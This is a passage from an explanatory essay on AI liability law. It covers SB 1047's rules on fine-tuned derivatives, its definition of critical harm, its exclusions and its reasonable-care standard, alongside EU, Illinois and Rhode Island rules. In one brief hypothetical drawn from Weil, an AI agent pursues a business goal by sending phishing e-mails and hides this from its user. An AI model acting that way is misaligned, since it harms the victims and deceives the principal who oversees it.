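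A court would probably have adopted the sponsors' reading. It could have read "the cost of which" as describing the threshold itself, so that a derivative was any copy fine-tuned with less than that combined amount. It could also have relied on the category of copies combined with other software, since people nearly always run a model inside some other program. The California Legislature had also instructed courts to construe the act liberally to carry out its purposes. Still, a developer facing a claim for hundreds of millions of dollars would have argued for the literal reading.

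### What still reached the original developer

The gap would have mattered less than it seems, because several of the original developer's duties did not depend on the definition of a derivative. The safety protocol had to describe in detail how the developer's tests assessed the risks of "post-training modifications". This term covered changes to a model's capabilities by any means, including fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards, with no minimum for compute or cost. The protocol also had to address the possibility that someone would use the model to help build another dangerous model.

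The first versions of the bill included a test for whether a model had a "hazardous capability", and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis shows that a capability counted even if it would appear only after fine-tuning. The June 5 text specified fine-tuning by outside experts trying to bring out the capability. A developer could not have passed the test by showing that its model refused dangerous requests at release. The enrolled bill left more of the testing method to the developer but kept the duty to account for later modifications.

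The bill's ban on unreasonably risky releases also applied to critical harms that a covered model only "materially enabled". Suppose a terrorist group downloads a covered model, fine-tunes it for $50,000 and uses the result to make a weapon that kills thousands of people. Even if the modified copy is not legally a derivative, the Attorney General could argue that the original model materially enabled the attack, and that the developer should have foreseen such misuse and tested for it.

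The developer's two main defenses would then have been that it had taken reasonable care and that its release had made no real difference. The August amendments excluded harms not caused or materially enabled by the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model. Calvin gives the example of a malicious person who modifies a safe model but could just as easily have built a dangerous one from scratch. The developer would not be liable, because access to its model had not helped. According to the section-by-section summary, judges would likely ask whether the attacker would have managed anyway. For an open-weight developer, the second defense becomes stronger as other companies make comparable models available.

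Some of the bill's duties did not extend to copies outside the developer's control. The developer had to report safety incidents within 72 hours if they affected the covered model or derivatives it controlled, and the shutdown duty had the same limit for derivatives. The bill also required reasonable protections against unsafe modification of "the covered model and all covered model derivatives controlled by the developer", but the last four words may apply only to derivatives. On that reading, the developer of an open-weight model would have some duty to prevent unsafe changes to a model it no longer controlled. Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047* argued that the July text's duty to prevent downstream modifications would make large open-source models hard to develop or use in California. That objection had some basis, although the words "reasonable" and "appropriate"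 in the enrolled clause limit the duty.

The enrolled bill also voided any contract term that shifted liability under the act to someone in exchange for the use of a model. A developer therefore could not have licensed its weights for free on the condition that whoever fine-tuned them would pay for any catastrophe.

### The toolmaker objection

Opponents of this arrangement think the law should hold the person who does the harm liable. A hardware store, for example, is not liable for a burglary committed with a crowbar it sold. The comparison is strongest for modified models, because the user has changed the product as well as misused it. Product liability law often excuses a manufacturer when a buyer has substantially altered the goods, though less readily if the alteration was foreseeable. A critic quoted in Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with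 Key Amendments* (2024) also argues that developers lose control of a model once someone downloads it. Pillsbury, a law firm, describes the wider dispute as one over whether AI laws should regulate models and their developers or the technology's applications and uses.

Loss of control after release is also a reason to hold the original developer responsible, because a developer that knows it cannot correct a mistake later has more reason to check beforehand. It is also the only party that can check before the weights are public, and it knows more than anyone else about the training data and the model's weaknesses. If it tests once, thousands of hospitals, students and small firms do not each have to repeat the work, and few of them could test for weapons-related abilities. The people most likely to cause a catastrophe deliberately would not write a safety protocol whatever the law required,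 and could not pay for the damage afterward.

TheZvi goes further in the June commentary, arguing that anyone who thinks a developer's responsibility should end with the first fine-tune is close to wanting no rules for open models at all, since a developer could add safeguards that are trivial to undo and then disclaim responsibility for the results. This seems right about safeguards but is less convincing about capabilities that a fine-tuner adds with its own data and money, because the original developer may have had no practical way to discover them.

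The reply to the toolmaker objection is much stronger for cheap modifications than for expensive ones. Undoing a model's safeguards can cost far less than $10 million. A developer that has just spent $100 million on training can afford to try such modifications itself and see what the model does. It cannot reasonably test in advance every $50 million training program that a well-funded laboratory might later run with its own data.

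Judged this way, the carve-out for small fine-tuners was sensible. A much lower threshold would have burdened many harmless projects and done little about malicious developers, who would have ignored it. The exemption applied only to duties under SB 1047, so a person who spent $50,000 fine-tuning a model and used it to commit a crime would still have been subject to criminal law and ordinary lawsuits.

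The upper end of the exemption is harder to defend. A company that spent $50 million on fine-tuning at 2026 prices could have afforded its own safety tests, and would have known far more about its changes than the original developer did. SB 1047 would have imposed no duties on that company, because its fine-tuning used fewer than 3 × 10^25 operations. A $10 million threshold with no compute test would have assigned responsibility better. The standard of reasonable care would have eased the burden on the original developer, since a court is unlikely to expect anyone to foresee a stranger's $50 million project. But then nobody would have had a duty under the bill to examine what that project added.

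The cost of fine-tuning is also a poor guide to danger. A hospital chain might spend $100 million adapting a model to read scans and become a developer with the full set of duties, while a person who removed another model's safeguards for a few hundred dollars would have no duties. The threshold measures who did the work, and the bill relied on the original developer's tests to catch cheap, dangerous modifications. This reliance was the main burden for developers of open-weight models, and the Future of Life Institute's strict liability template would make that burden heavier.

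### Europe's one-third rule

The European Union later set a proportional threshold, much like California's abandoned 25%. Its AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, and the European Commission (2025) issued guidelines in July 2025 on when someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider. They do if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission generally presumes such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission expected few modifications at the time to reach that threshold. The threshold appears to still apply. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported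 in August 2026 that the rules had become enforceable.

If the original model took 10^26 operations, Europe's threshold of a third is about 3.3 × 10^25. Both fine-tunes of 4 × 10^25 operations in the table would exceed it, including the $8 million one, because Europe's rule doesn't depend on cost. The other two would not. If the original took 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold rises to about 1.7 × 10^26 and none of the four would exceed it, whereas SB 1047's threshold was fixed and would not have changed.

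A proportional line depends on the original model's training compute, which its developer may keep secret. California's June 5 text would have required developers to share the information fine-tuners needed. The Commission instead provides a substitute line. According to Freshfields, another law firm, modifiers who neither know nor can estimate the original compute use a third of 10^25 operations if the model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 if it is an ordinary general-purpose model. For a systemic-risk model, the substitute is about 3.3 × 10^24, roughly a tenth of the line for a model known to have taken 10^26. The fine-tune of 2 × 10^25 operations would far exceed the substitute line. Companies planning large modifications therefore have some reason to prefer models whose developers publish their compute.

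Becoming a provider is also less burdensome than becoming a developer would have been under SB 1047. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the modifier's obligations are limited to the modification. In California, a fine-tuner above both thresholds would have taken on every duty of a company that had trained the model from scratch. A European modifier that crosses the threshold with a model in the most capable class must still notify the Commission within two weeks, giving its compute estimate to two significant figures and explaining how it made the estimate.

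The EU's fine-tuning threshold applies only when a company modifies a model that another company provides. Orrick reports that when the original provider fine-tunes its own model, the result always counts as the same model, however much compute it uses. SB 1047 made no such distinction, so a developer that put 4 × 10^25 operations and $15 million into fine-tuning its own covered model would have created a new covered model.

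Neither rule puts duties on a person who removes a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of the original compute. Such a modification falls far below the one-third threshold, so the Commission would have to show a significant change without relying on the presumption.

### Fine-tuning in SB 53

California's SB 53, the disclosure law that succeeded SB 1047, dropped the category of derivatives and the separate fine-tuning threshold. It sets a single compute threshold of 10^26 operations and counts the developer's later fine-tuning toward it, so fine-tuning can take a model over the threshold. This resolves SB 1047's ambiguity about which stages of training count. The heaviest duties also depend on annual revenue, so a small company that fine-tunes a very large open-weight model does not take them on.

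## Which harms count under the bills

For models that met its compute and cost thresholds, SB 1047 required companies to test and add safeguards, and banned unreasonably risky releases. These rules concerned only "critical harm", a short list of catastrophes that left out most of the ways people misuse AI.

### The two definitions

The California Legislature's enrolled text lists four kinds of critical harm. In each, a covered model or a derivative must have caused or "materially enabled" the harm:

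- Someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties.
- Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and the model either carried them out or gave precise instructions for them.
- A model acting with limited human oversight causes mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, through conduct that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it.
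- Some other grave harm to public safety and security occurs that is comparably severe.

The bill does not define "mass casualties". A nerve agent that killed 200 people would surely qualify, but one that killed six might not. The weapons category also has no dollar threshold for damage, so a radiological device that made a business district unusable for years without hurting anyone would count only if a court found the harm comparable to the other harms the bill lists.

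The kind of harm matters as well as its size. Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would have a debilitating effect on security, public health or safety in California, so a $600 million ransomware attack on a clothing retailer would probably not count. A theft of the same amount by a swindler using a cloned voice would not fit any of the first three categories either, because a person would be directing the crime. If a model ran the fraud largely by itself, the third category could apply. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed limiting that category to serious or violent felonies, which would probably have excluded most fraud.

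The Illinois General Assembly's SB 3444 uses the same term more narrowly:

| | SB 1047 | SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum harm to people | "Mass casualties", with no number | Death or serious injury of 100 people |
| Minimum damage | $500 million, rising with inflation | $1 billion, to property |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Mass casualties only | Either minimum |
| A person follows the model's instructions for a cyberattack | Counts if the target is critical infrastructure | Does not count |
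| The model itself commits what would be a crime | Counts if human oversight was limited | Counts if there was no meaningful human intervention |
| Other harms of similar severity | Count | Do not count |
| Exclusions | Three | None |

A narrow definition of harm limited a developer's duties in California, but limited its immunity in Illinois. Under Illinois's SB 3444, a developer would have faced ordinary negligence law if a biological attack seriously injured 99 people, but could have been immune if the attack seriously injured 100. The bill would also have given no protection to a developer whose model told a human hacker how to destroy a power grid.

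### What "materially enable" means

A model rarely causes a catastrophe alone, so most cases would depend on whether it had "materially enabled" one. Neither bill defines the phrase. SB 1047 originally covered harms that a model "enabled", and the August 2024 amendments added "materially". TheZvi reads "materially enabled" as requiring a significant contribution that made a real difference to the outcome, and thinks courts would probably have read "enabled" the same way.

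*My takes on SB 1047*, a LessWrong forum post whose author checked the legal terms with a law professor, argues that a model that halves the cost of making a biological weapon probably has not materially enabled the attack, because a determined terrorist would have paid double. A model probably has materially enabled it if it cuts the cost a hundredfold or gives advice no human expert would give. A commenter adds that whether such advice counts depends on how hard it is to hire an expert without scruples.

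The underlying question is one of causation, and lawyers usually begin with the "but-for" test: would the harm have happened anyway? Suppose, with invented figures, that an amateur has a 1% chance of carrying out an attack without the model and a 10% chance with it. If the attack succeeds, nobody can know for certain whether the model made the difference, but the odds are easy to calculate, assuming the model never makes an attacker less likely to succeed:

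chance that the model made the difference = 1 − (chance of success without it ÷ chance of success with it)

If the amateur's attack succeeds, there is a 90% chance that the model made the difference. Civil courts generally decide facts by what is more likely than not, so the model must more than double an attacker's chance of success to meet that standard. For a skilled group whose chance rises from 60% to 90%, the model adds 30 percentage points of risk, over three times as much as for the amateur, but the chance that it made the difference is only one in three. On this test alone, the developer would be responsible for the amateur's attack but not the skilled group's. A court could avoid this result by reading "enable" more loosely than "cause".

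### The three exclusions

Early versions of SB 1047 had a single test of added risk. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's April 2024 analysis describes a "hazardous capability" as one that could be used to cause a listed harm in a way that would be "significantly more difficult" without a covered model. The Assembly committee removed this test in June because it was too broad. It gave the example of a robot that goes on a stabbing spree, whose maker could have escaped the bill by pointing out that anyone can stab people with a knife. The enrolled text has three narrower exclusions instead.

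#### Public information

Harm does not count if it results from information that an ordinary person could reasonably have found in public sources other than a covered model or derivative. This exclusion wouldn't help the maker of the stabbing robot, because the robot's actions are not information.

The committee admitted that its first wording, which excluded information that was "otherwise publicly accessible", was imperfect. That wording would in effect have given AI developers some of the protection that Section 230, a federal law, gives websites for what their users post. It also ignored the possibility that another advanced AI had put the information online. The enrolled text addresses the second problem by not counting covered models as public sources, at least where the information can be traced to one.

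The August amendments added the phrase "ordinary person". According to Calvin, the phrase was meant to clarify that information is not public merely because a specialist could find it. If a model combined obscure virology papers into a method for making and releasing a bioweapon, a task that would otherwise require an expert, the resulting attack would still be a critical harm.

Commenters on *My takes on SB 1047* disagreed about how much the exclusion for public information protects developers. One argued that the law's "ordinary person" knows very little, so a developer could be liable for a model that only explained public science unusually well. The commenter thought this unfair, since nobody would hold a popular science teacher on YouTube liable for the same explanation. Another replied that the test was what an ordinary person could access, which includes answers from smaller models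 that the bill did not cover. This second reading fits the text better, and it means the exclusion would have grown as small models improved, since whatever they could explain would have counted as public information. The later state laws, *California SB 53* (2025) and Illinois SB 315, closed off that argument by excluding information only if it is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, a term that covers small general-purpose models as well as large ones.

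#### Other software

The second exclusion deals with covered models that someone has connected to other programs, which may themselves be AI models. Harm from such a combination counts only if the covered model made a material difference to what the other program could do. Suppose criminals buy a program that can already shut down a water system, and connect a covered model to it so they can give the program orders in plain English. The combination is a "covered model derivative" under the bill, so without this exclusion the model's developer might be held responsible for the attack. If the model had instead found the flaw that let the program into the water system, the exclusion would not apply.

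These first two exclusions are the bill's test of marginal risk. One excludes what the public could already find out, and the other excludes what other software could already do. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* says of the first that the bill covers "only" marginal risks, not weapons recipes that anyone can find with a search engine.

#### The developer's own part

Under the third exclusion, harm counts only if the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of the model caused or materially enabled it. The word "storage" matters for closed models because a developer with weak security could not defend itself by arguing that thieves, not the company, released the weights.

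While the basic definition is about what the model contributed to the attack, the third exclusion is about what would have happened without this developer, which may depend on its competitors. Suppose two companies have released covered models that explain the same obscure technique. Neither can cite the other's model to show that the technique was public information, since covered models do not count as public sources. But each can argue under the third exclusion that the attacker would otherwise have used the other model. If courts accepted both arguments, neither company would be responsible for an attack that was impossible without at least one of the models. Courts have ways to prevent this when two wrongdoers both contribute to an injury, but it is less clear that those methods would apply when the attacker used only one of the models.

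### A worked example

Suppose a man with no scientific training wants to make a biological weapon. He asks a covered model for a procedure, and it repeats one from a paper anyone can read online. He follows the procedure and fails, as novices usually do, at a step that takes practice. He then sends the model a description and photographs of the failure, and it identifies his mistake and explains how to correct it. He succeeds, and his attack kills 200 people.

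If the model had only repeated the paper, the developer would have had a strong defense under the first exclusion. The model's help with the difficult step is harder to judge, and a court would have to decide several questions.

If a model diagnosed a man's mistake from his photographs and told him how to correct it, a court would first have to decide whether that help was public information. The developer might find the same correction in a laboratory manual or an old forum post. The Attorney General would answer that an ordinary person could not have known which of many pages applied to this failure, and that no public source had diagnosed this man's mistake from his photographs. The developer's best evidence might be showing that a smaller model not covered by the bill gives the same advice when given the same photographs.

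The bill's wording also creates a problem, because it excludes "harms" enabled by public information, and the published procedure helped enable this one. A developer could argue that the whole attack is therefore excluded, whatever else the model did. A court would probably reject this argument, because almost every attack relies on some public knowledge and the definition would then cover very little. It would more likely set the published procedure aside and consider whether the model's remaining help materially enabled the attack.

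That depends on what the man would have done without the model. He might have given up, kept trying until he got it right, or paid a chemist or biologist to help him. Experiments comparing novices with and without a model could measure how often people like him get past the step, but not what he would have done. His conversations with the model would be better evidence. The developer of a closed model may have them on record, but if the man ran an open-weight model on his own computer, investigators would have to recover them from the machine.

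If the Attorney General won on all these points, the attack would count as a critical harm, but the court would still have to decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

### Harms below the floor

A high floor excludes some serious harms. A model might contribute to twenty deaths or to $400 million of fraud without causing a critical harm as the bill defines it, and a developer concerned only with the bill could ignore both.

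Supporters of SB 1047 could reply that negligence law already covers smaller harms, and that the bill left that law in place. California has since made some suits over AI harms easier. *Civil Code section 1714.46*, added by a 2025 bill, AB 316, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The section sets no minimum level of harm.

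People are bringing such cases. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counted eight suits by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in a single week of October 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three suits that month in San Francisco, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. Another lawsuit, described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, alleges that ChatGPT gave a North Carolina woman a personalized plan to murder her husband. These are allegations, and a filed lawsuit shows only that such claims can be brought in court, not that plaintiffs will win or that developers are taking more care as a result.

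Ordinary law is weaker when harm is spread thinly or results from deliberate misuse. Few victims of thinly spread harm have a reason to sue. For example, $400 million of fraud might cost four million people $100 each. Class actions and attorneys general can only partly solve this problem. In misuse cases, a defendant can argue that someone else's independent act broke the chain of causation. A California Legislature analysis of AB 316 lists this argument among the defenses in California tort law, and the section the bill adds still allows evidence about causation and foreseeability. The defense would be especially useful to the developer of an open-weight model that a stranger had modified and used for a crime.

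Reserving special duties for the largest harms makes sense because ordinary liability deters least when the damage exceeds what a company could pay. Some of the precautions also help prevent harms too small to count under the bills. A developer that tests whether its model can help someone kill thousands with a pathogen will probably notice if it can help someone kill ten, although those tests would do nothing to protect a suicidal teenager.

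A legislature can deal separately with harms that affect few people. SB 3261, an Anthropic-backed rival to SB 3444, would have set up a reporting system for incidents that could kill or seriously injure at least 50 people. But it would also have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress, with no minimum number of victims, according to Fortune (2026).

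SB 1047 also required less harm for a fine than many summaries suggested. TheZvi's guide describes the fines as applying when a violation leads to a critical harm, but the enrolled text allowed them for any violation that caused a death, an injury, property damage or theft. Suppose a developer neglected the security measures that the bill required, and thieves took the weights and used the model to disable a hospital's computers, killing one patient. The Attorney General could have sought a fine even though one death is not a mass casualty.

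## Reasonable care and strict liability

Under SB 1047, a developer whose model contributed to a critical harm would have been liable only if the Attorney General showed that the developer had breached one of the bill's duties. Most of those duties amounted to taking reasonable care. Several other proposals do not require a breach and make the developer liable for the harm however careful it was.

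### What a developer owed

Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it, be able to shut it down and write a safety protocol. The California Legislature's enrolled text added four duties before release. The developer had to:

- assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm;
- record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them;
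- take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place;
- take reasonable care to make the model's actions, and any critical harm they caused, traceable to the model.

The same duties applied before the developer used the model for anything except training, testing or legal compliance. A company that wanted a new model to write its internal software would have had to meet these duties first, even if it never planned to offer the model to the public.

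The bill also banned the use or release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Unlike the safeguard duties, which depend on how careful the developer was, this ban depends on how risky the model is. Under a literal reading, a developer that tested thoroughly but missed a danger could have violated it. TheZvi assumes that a developer would be liable only if it had failed to take reasonable care. A court would probably have reached the same result by asking whether the risk was unreasonable given what the developer could have known, but the text allows a stricter reading.

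Some duties continued after release. Each year the developer had to re-examine its safeguards, hire an outside auditor (starting in 2026), and send the Attorney General a statement signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The statement had to assess the risk that the safety protocol would fail to prevent a critical harm even if the developer followed it.

Developers of open-weight models would have found it harder to show that their safeguards were adequate. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) notes that a committed person could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. If the underlying model was dangerous, the developer would have needed to show care in another way, perhaps by removing hazardous training data or by giving the weights only to trusted researchers. According to Brookings,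 the bill made open release harder only to the extent that a jury would think it careless to release a dangerous model without restrictions, and existing negligence law may already have had that effect.

### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

Until August 2024, the bill required more than reasonable care. A developer's safety protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that it would prevent critical harms. As Brookings points out, the bill's text stated that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The bill never required developers to prove every possible use of a model safe, although opponents told legislators that it did. A group of Caltech researchers called such proof virtually impossible.

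The August 15 amendments replaced the phrase with "reasonable care" throughout. Calvin explained that models can behave in unexpected ways and that nobody can foresee every harm.

The two standards differ most when the science is poor. Suppose a developer runs every known test, but the tests are so crude that nobody can tell whether the model would help someone make a weapon. The developer has probably taken reasonable care in testing, but it can hardly offer assurance that the model is safe. That uncertainty was a reason to hold the model back under the old wording, whereas the new wording would let the developer argue that it had done all that anyone could expect. The Attorney General could still have invoked the ban on unreasonable risk.

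TheZvi calls the new standard more relaxed, and Brookings expected less rigor about safety in exchange for more legal certainty. The loss of rigor may have been small in practice, because the old standard was also hard to enforce. Weil (2024) had warned in May, in *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, that the state would struggle to prove that a protocol failed to provide reasonable assurance if nobody had thought of a better one.

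Negligence law already required reasonable care, so the amended bill added little to the standard that developers would have to meet in a lawsuit after an accident. Its main additions were requirements for published safety protocols and audits, new powers for the Attorney General, and an explicit ban on unreasonably risky releases.

### The four factors

The same amendments told courts what to consider in deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

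1. the quality of its safety protocol;
2. how faithfully it carried out the protocol;
3. whether the protocol and its implementation were inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers of similarly powerful models;
4. how rigorously it investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risk of critical harm.

All four were "relevant but not conclusive". Following an excellent protocol exactly was good evidence of care, but the developer could still lose if the Attorney General showed that a reasonable company would have done more. A developer could also win after departing from its protocol, if the departure was sensible. The protocol therefore did not provide a safe harbor, unlike the one in Illinois's SB 3444.

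The third factor made industry practice relevant, which helps a developer if its competitors are careless too. But the factor was not conclusive, so a court could still have found the whole industry careless. American courts have long had that power. In the 1932 *T.J. Hooper* case, tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios then, but the court held the owners liable because radios were cheap and plainly useful.

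The fourth factor addresses Ramakrishnan's worry that liability can discourage developers from looking for new risks and disclosing them, even though society depends heavily on them to do both. A developer that investigates a risk creates documents that a plaintiff can later use to show that it knew of the danger. SB 1047 would have reduced this disincentive, but not removed it, by requiring the investigation and giving developers credit for doing it well. A plaintiff could still have used the signing officer's yearly estimate of how the protocol might fail, for example, as its strongest evidence.

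Developers also had to "consider" industry best practices and guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under the enrolled text, a developer with a good reason could reject the guidance after considering it. Campus Technology therefore overstated the requirement when it described adherence to NIST standards as an element of reasonable care.

### What the Attorney General could do

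Only the Attorney General could have sued under the bill, but victims could still have brought ordinary lawsuits and might have used the published protocols and audit reports as evidence.

The bill would have capped civil penalties at 10% of the market cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a $100 million training run. Weil grants that training cost is easy to calculate but objects that it may have little to do with risk. He wants penalties that depend on how much danger a model creates. The bill's damage threshold supports his objection, since the smallest cyberattack that met it would have caused $500 million in damage, 50 times the maximum first penalty for that training run.

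Damages were a much larger threat than the fines. The Attorney General could seek monetary damages, though the bill did not specify whose losses they would cover or whether victims would receive the money. Punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the defendant, were available under an existing section of California's civil code that requires malice, oppression or fraud, so ordinary carelessness would not have been enough.

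The Attorney General could act before anyone was hurt by seeking a civil penalty for a violation that posed "an imminent risk or threat to public safety" or by asking a court for an injunction. The text allowed injunctions for any violation, but according to Calvin, courts grant them under existing California law only to prevent irreparable injury. Before the August amendments, the Attorney General could also have sought penalties for careless practices that had not yet endangered anyone. Afterward, a developer that ignored the duty to write a protocol but caused no harm or imminent danger would have faced at most a court order to write one.

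This concession disappointed supporters most. The state kept its power to seek injunctions, so the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus overstated the change when he complained, in *Why California’s AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, that the state could now use the bill only after something really bad had happened. The more serious difficulty was learning of a danger in time to seek an injunction. A developer had to publish its protocol before training, but it did not have to send the Attorney General its risk assessment until 30 days after it first used or released the model. Unless a whistleblower or an incident report alerted the state, it might have learned of a dangerous open-weight release only after people had downloaded the weights, when no injunction could recall them.

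### A $20 million safeguard

Lawyers and economists often treat reasonable care as a comparison of costs. On this view, negligence law requires a precaution if:

cost of the precaution < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $5 billion of harm, and a $20 million safeguard would reduce the chance to 0.2%. The safeguard would cut the expected harm by $40 million, from $50 million to $10 million. Because it costs half that amount, reasonable care requires the safeguard.

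A developer that skips the safeguard expects to pay $50 million under either rule. If it buys the safeguard and an accident happens anyway, it owes nothing under negligence. Under strict liability, it still faces a one-in-five-hundred chance of a $5 billion judgment, which averages out to $10 million. A developer that can pay such a judgment buys the safeguard under both rules.

The result changes when the developer's assets are far below $5 billion, because the developer cannot lose more than it has. The table shows the average cost of each choice, including the safeguard, assuming courts always judge care correctly.

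| Developer's assets | Rule | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Buys it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion or more | Negligence | $50 million | $20 million | Yes |
| $5 billion or more | Strict liability | $50 million | $30 million | Yes |
| $2.2 billion | Negligence | $22 million | $20 million | Yes |
| $2.2 billion | Strict liability | $22 million | $24.4 million | No |
| $1 billion | Negligence | $10 million | $20 million | No |
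| $1 billion | Strict liability | $10 million | $22 million | No |

A developer with $1 billion would rather risk bankruptcy than pay for the safeguard under either rule. Surprisingly, the developer with $2.2 billion takes more care under negligence, the milder rule, because buying the safeguard removes all of its liability under that rule but only four-fifths under strict liability.

SB 1047 would have required courts to make affiliated companies all pay if they had purposely and unreasonably arranged their corporate structure to avoid liability and this would prevent the state from collecting. A rich company could not have escaped liability by putting its model in a subsidiary with few assets. But the rule did not address developers too small to pay. Larger fines would not deter them either, since they could not pay those after a catastrophe. An injunction or an insurance requirement might,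 because these take effect before a catastrophe.

The table's figures also hold only if the state can prove carelessness. Suppose the evidence is technical and the developer controls it, so a court would recognize only 30% of the time that skipping the safeguard was careless. Under negligence, a rich developer would then expect to pay only $15 million for skipping the safeguard, which is less than the safeguard's $20 million cost. The chance of proof has to exceed 40% before the developer would save money by buying it. Strict liability doesn't require proof of carelessness, which is the best reason for preferring it when developers can pay.

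### Weil's tort proposals

Strict liability already applies to a few unusual activities, such as blasting. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* adds the example of keeping a pet tiger. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American tort law, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is not in common usage and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

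Weil thinks the most powerful AI models pass both tests, because nobody knows how to make them reliably safe and very few companies train models with more than 10^26 operations. He concedes that courts may be reluctant to call a kind of software development abnormally dangerous. They would have some reason to be, because many of the injuries would come from using the models, which is common even though training the largest ones is not. A state legislature could settle the question by statute.

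The main advantage Weil claims for strict liability is that it rewards developers for inventing precautions. Suppose the developer in the example could spend another $6 million on research that would cut the remaining chance of an accident from 0.2% to 0.05%, reducing expected harm by $7.5 million. The developer has little reason to do this research under negligence, because a court is unlikely to find it negligent for failing to discover a technique that nobody had thought of. Under strict liability, the developer would be liable for the harm either way, so the research would save it more in expected damages than it costs.

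Strict liability doesn't address harms too large for anyone to pay for or insure, so Weil adds punitive damages. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of a law review article, proposes charging developers for such risks when a related but smaller accident occurs. Suppose a model has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of causing a $200 billion catastrophe, an expected harm of $20 million. It also has a 1% chance of causing a $50 million accident through the same kind of failure. If courts add $2 billion in punitive damages when the smaller accident happens, the developer's expected payment for the catastrophic risk is $20 million, equal to the expected harm.

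Existing law does not allow this. Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, and courts have never based them on injuries that might have happened but did not. The award in the example is also 40 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court held in 2003 that few awards above a single-digit multiple will satisfy the Constitution. Legislation could change the first two rules more easily than the constitutional limit.

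The scheme also relies on small accidents that give warning of large ones. In the discussion below the summary, Weil agrees that it would work poorly if developers expected few such warnings. He also sees a danger that developers would learn to prevent the small accidents while doing little to prevent the catastrophe. He would therefore award punitive damages only to the extent that the best ways of preventing the small accident would also have reduced the larger risk. Courts would then have to make a difficult technical judgment.

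Weil's third proposal is compulsory liability insurance, with more coverage required for more dangerous models. If strict liability applied and the developer with $1 billion had to insure for the full $5 billion, a fair premium would be about $50 million without the safeguard and $10 million with it. To save that $40 million, the developer would spend $20 million on the safeguard, provided that the insurer could check that it worked. The insurer would also judge the release, perhaps more cautiously than the developer.

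Insurance is also the basis of an objection to strict liability in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (Geistfeld, 2026). Geistfeld is the law professor who leads the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI. Many people already have insurance that pays for their injuries. If companies must insure against the same injuries, they pass on the cost, and people pay twice for some of the same coverage. Geistfeld argues that strict liability could leave the people it protects worse off when the extra insurance costs more than the added safety is worth. This argument seems strong for everyday injuries. It is weaker for catastrophes, where the main purpose of liability is to prevent the harm and even a modest reduction in risk could be worth a great deal.

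### Rhode Island's S 358

Weil helped design a narrower rule for Rhode Island. The Rhode Island General Assembly's press release *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025) presents Senate bill S 358 and House bill H 5224 as one proposal about harm that the user did not intend.

The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025) copied SB 1047's compute and cost thresholds for covered models. It had no minimum level of harm. A developer would have been strictly liable to an injured person who was not using the model if two conditions held:

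- The model did something that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if an adult human of sound mind had done it.
- Neither the user nor anyone who had modified the model intended that conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it.

In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) describes a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to send phishing e-mails and steal people's identities, and it hides this from the user. The user is innocent, and the victims may be unable to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken. Under the Rhode Island bill, they would only have to show that a person who did the same things would have committed a tort, and that the user could not have expected the agent's conduct.

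This is strict liability for the developer, but it still requires fault in the model's conduct. Similarly, an employer is liable when an employee drives negligently on the job, however carefully the company chose its drivers. Many torts and crimes require a state of mind such as intent, so the bill required courts to presume that the model had the state of mind they would infer if a person had acted the same way. The developer could try to rebut the presumption, but not by arguing that AI systems have no mental states.

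The bill would have given developers two affirmative defenses, with the burden of proof on the developer. The first applied if the model had met the standard of care for humans who perform the same function. The second covered a "capabilities failure", in which a model performs worse than its user expected but does nothing that would be wrongful if a human did it. For example, if a driving system hit a child whom no attentive driver could have avoided, its developer would not have been liable merely because the owner had expected superhuman reflexes.

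S 358 would not have applied to the misuse that most concerned SB 1047's supporters. A terrorist who uses a model to make a weapon intends the harm, so the second condition is not met and the developer is not liable under the bill. Open-weight developers therefore faced much less risk from S 358 than they would from a general rule of strict liability, though they would still have had to pay for accidents caused by copies they could not correct.

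The bill did not pass. On March 18, 2025, the Senate committee recommended holding it for further study, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 358* (2025). BillTrack50's *RI S0358* (2025) lists it as dead that June.

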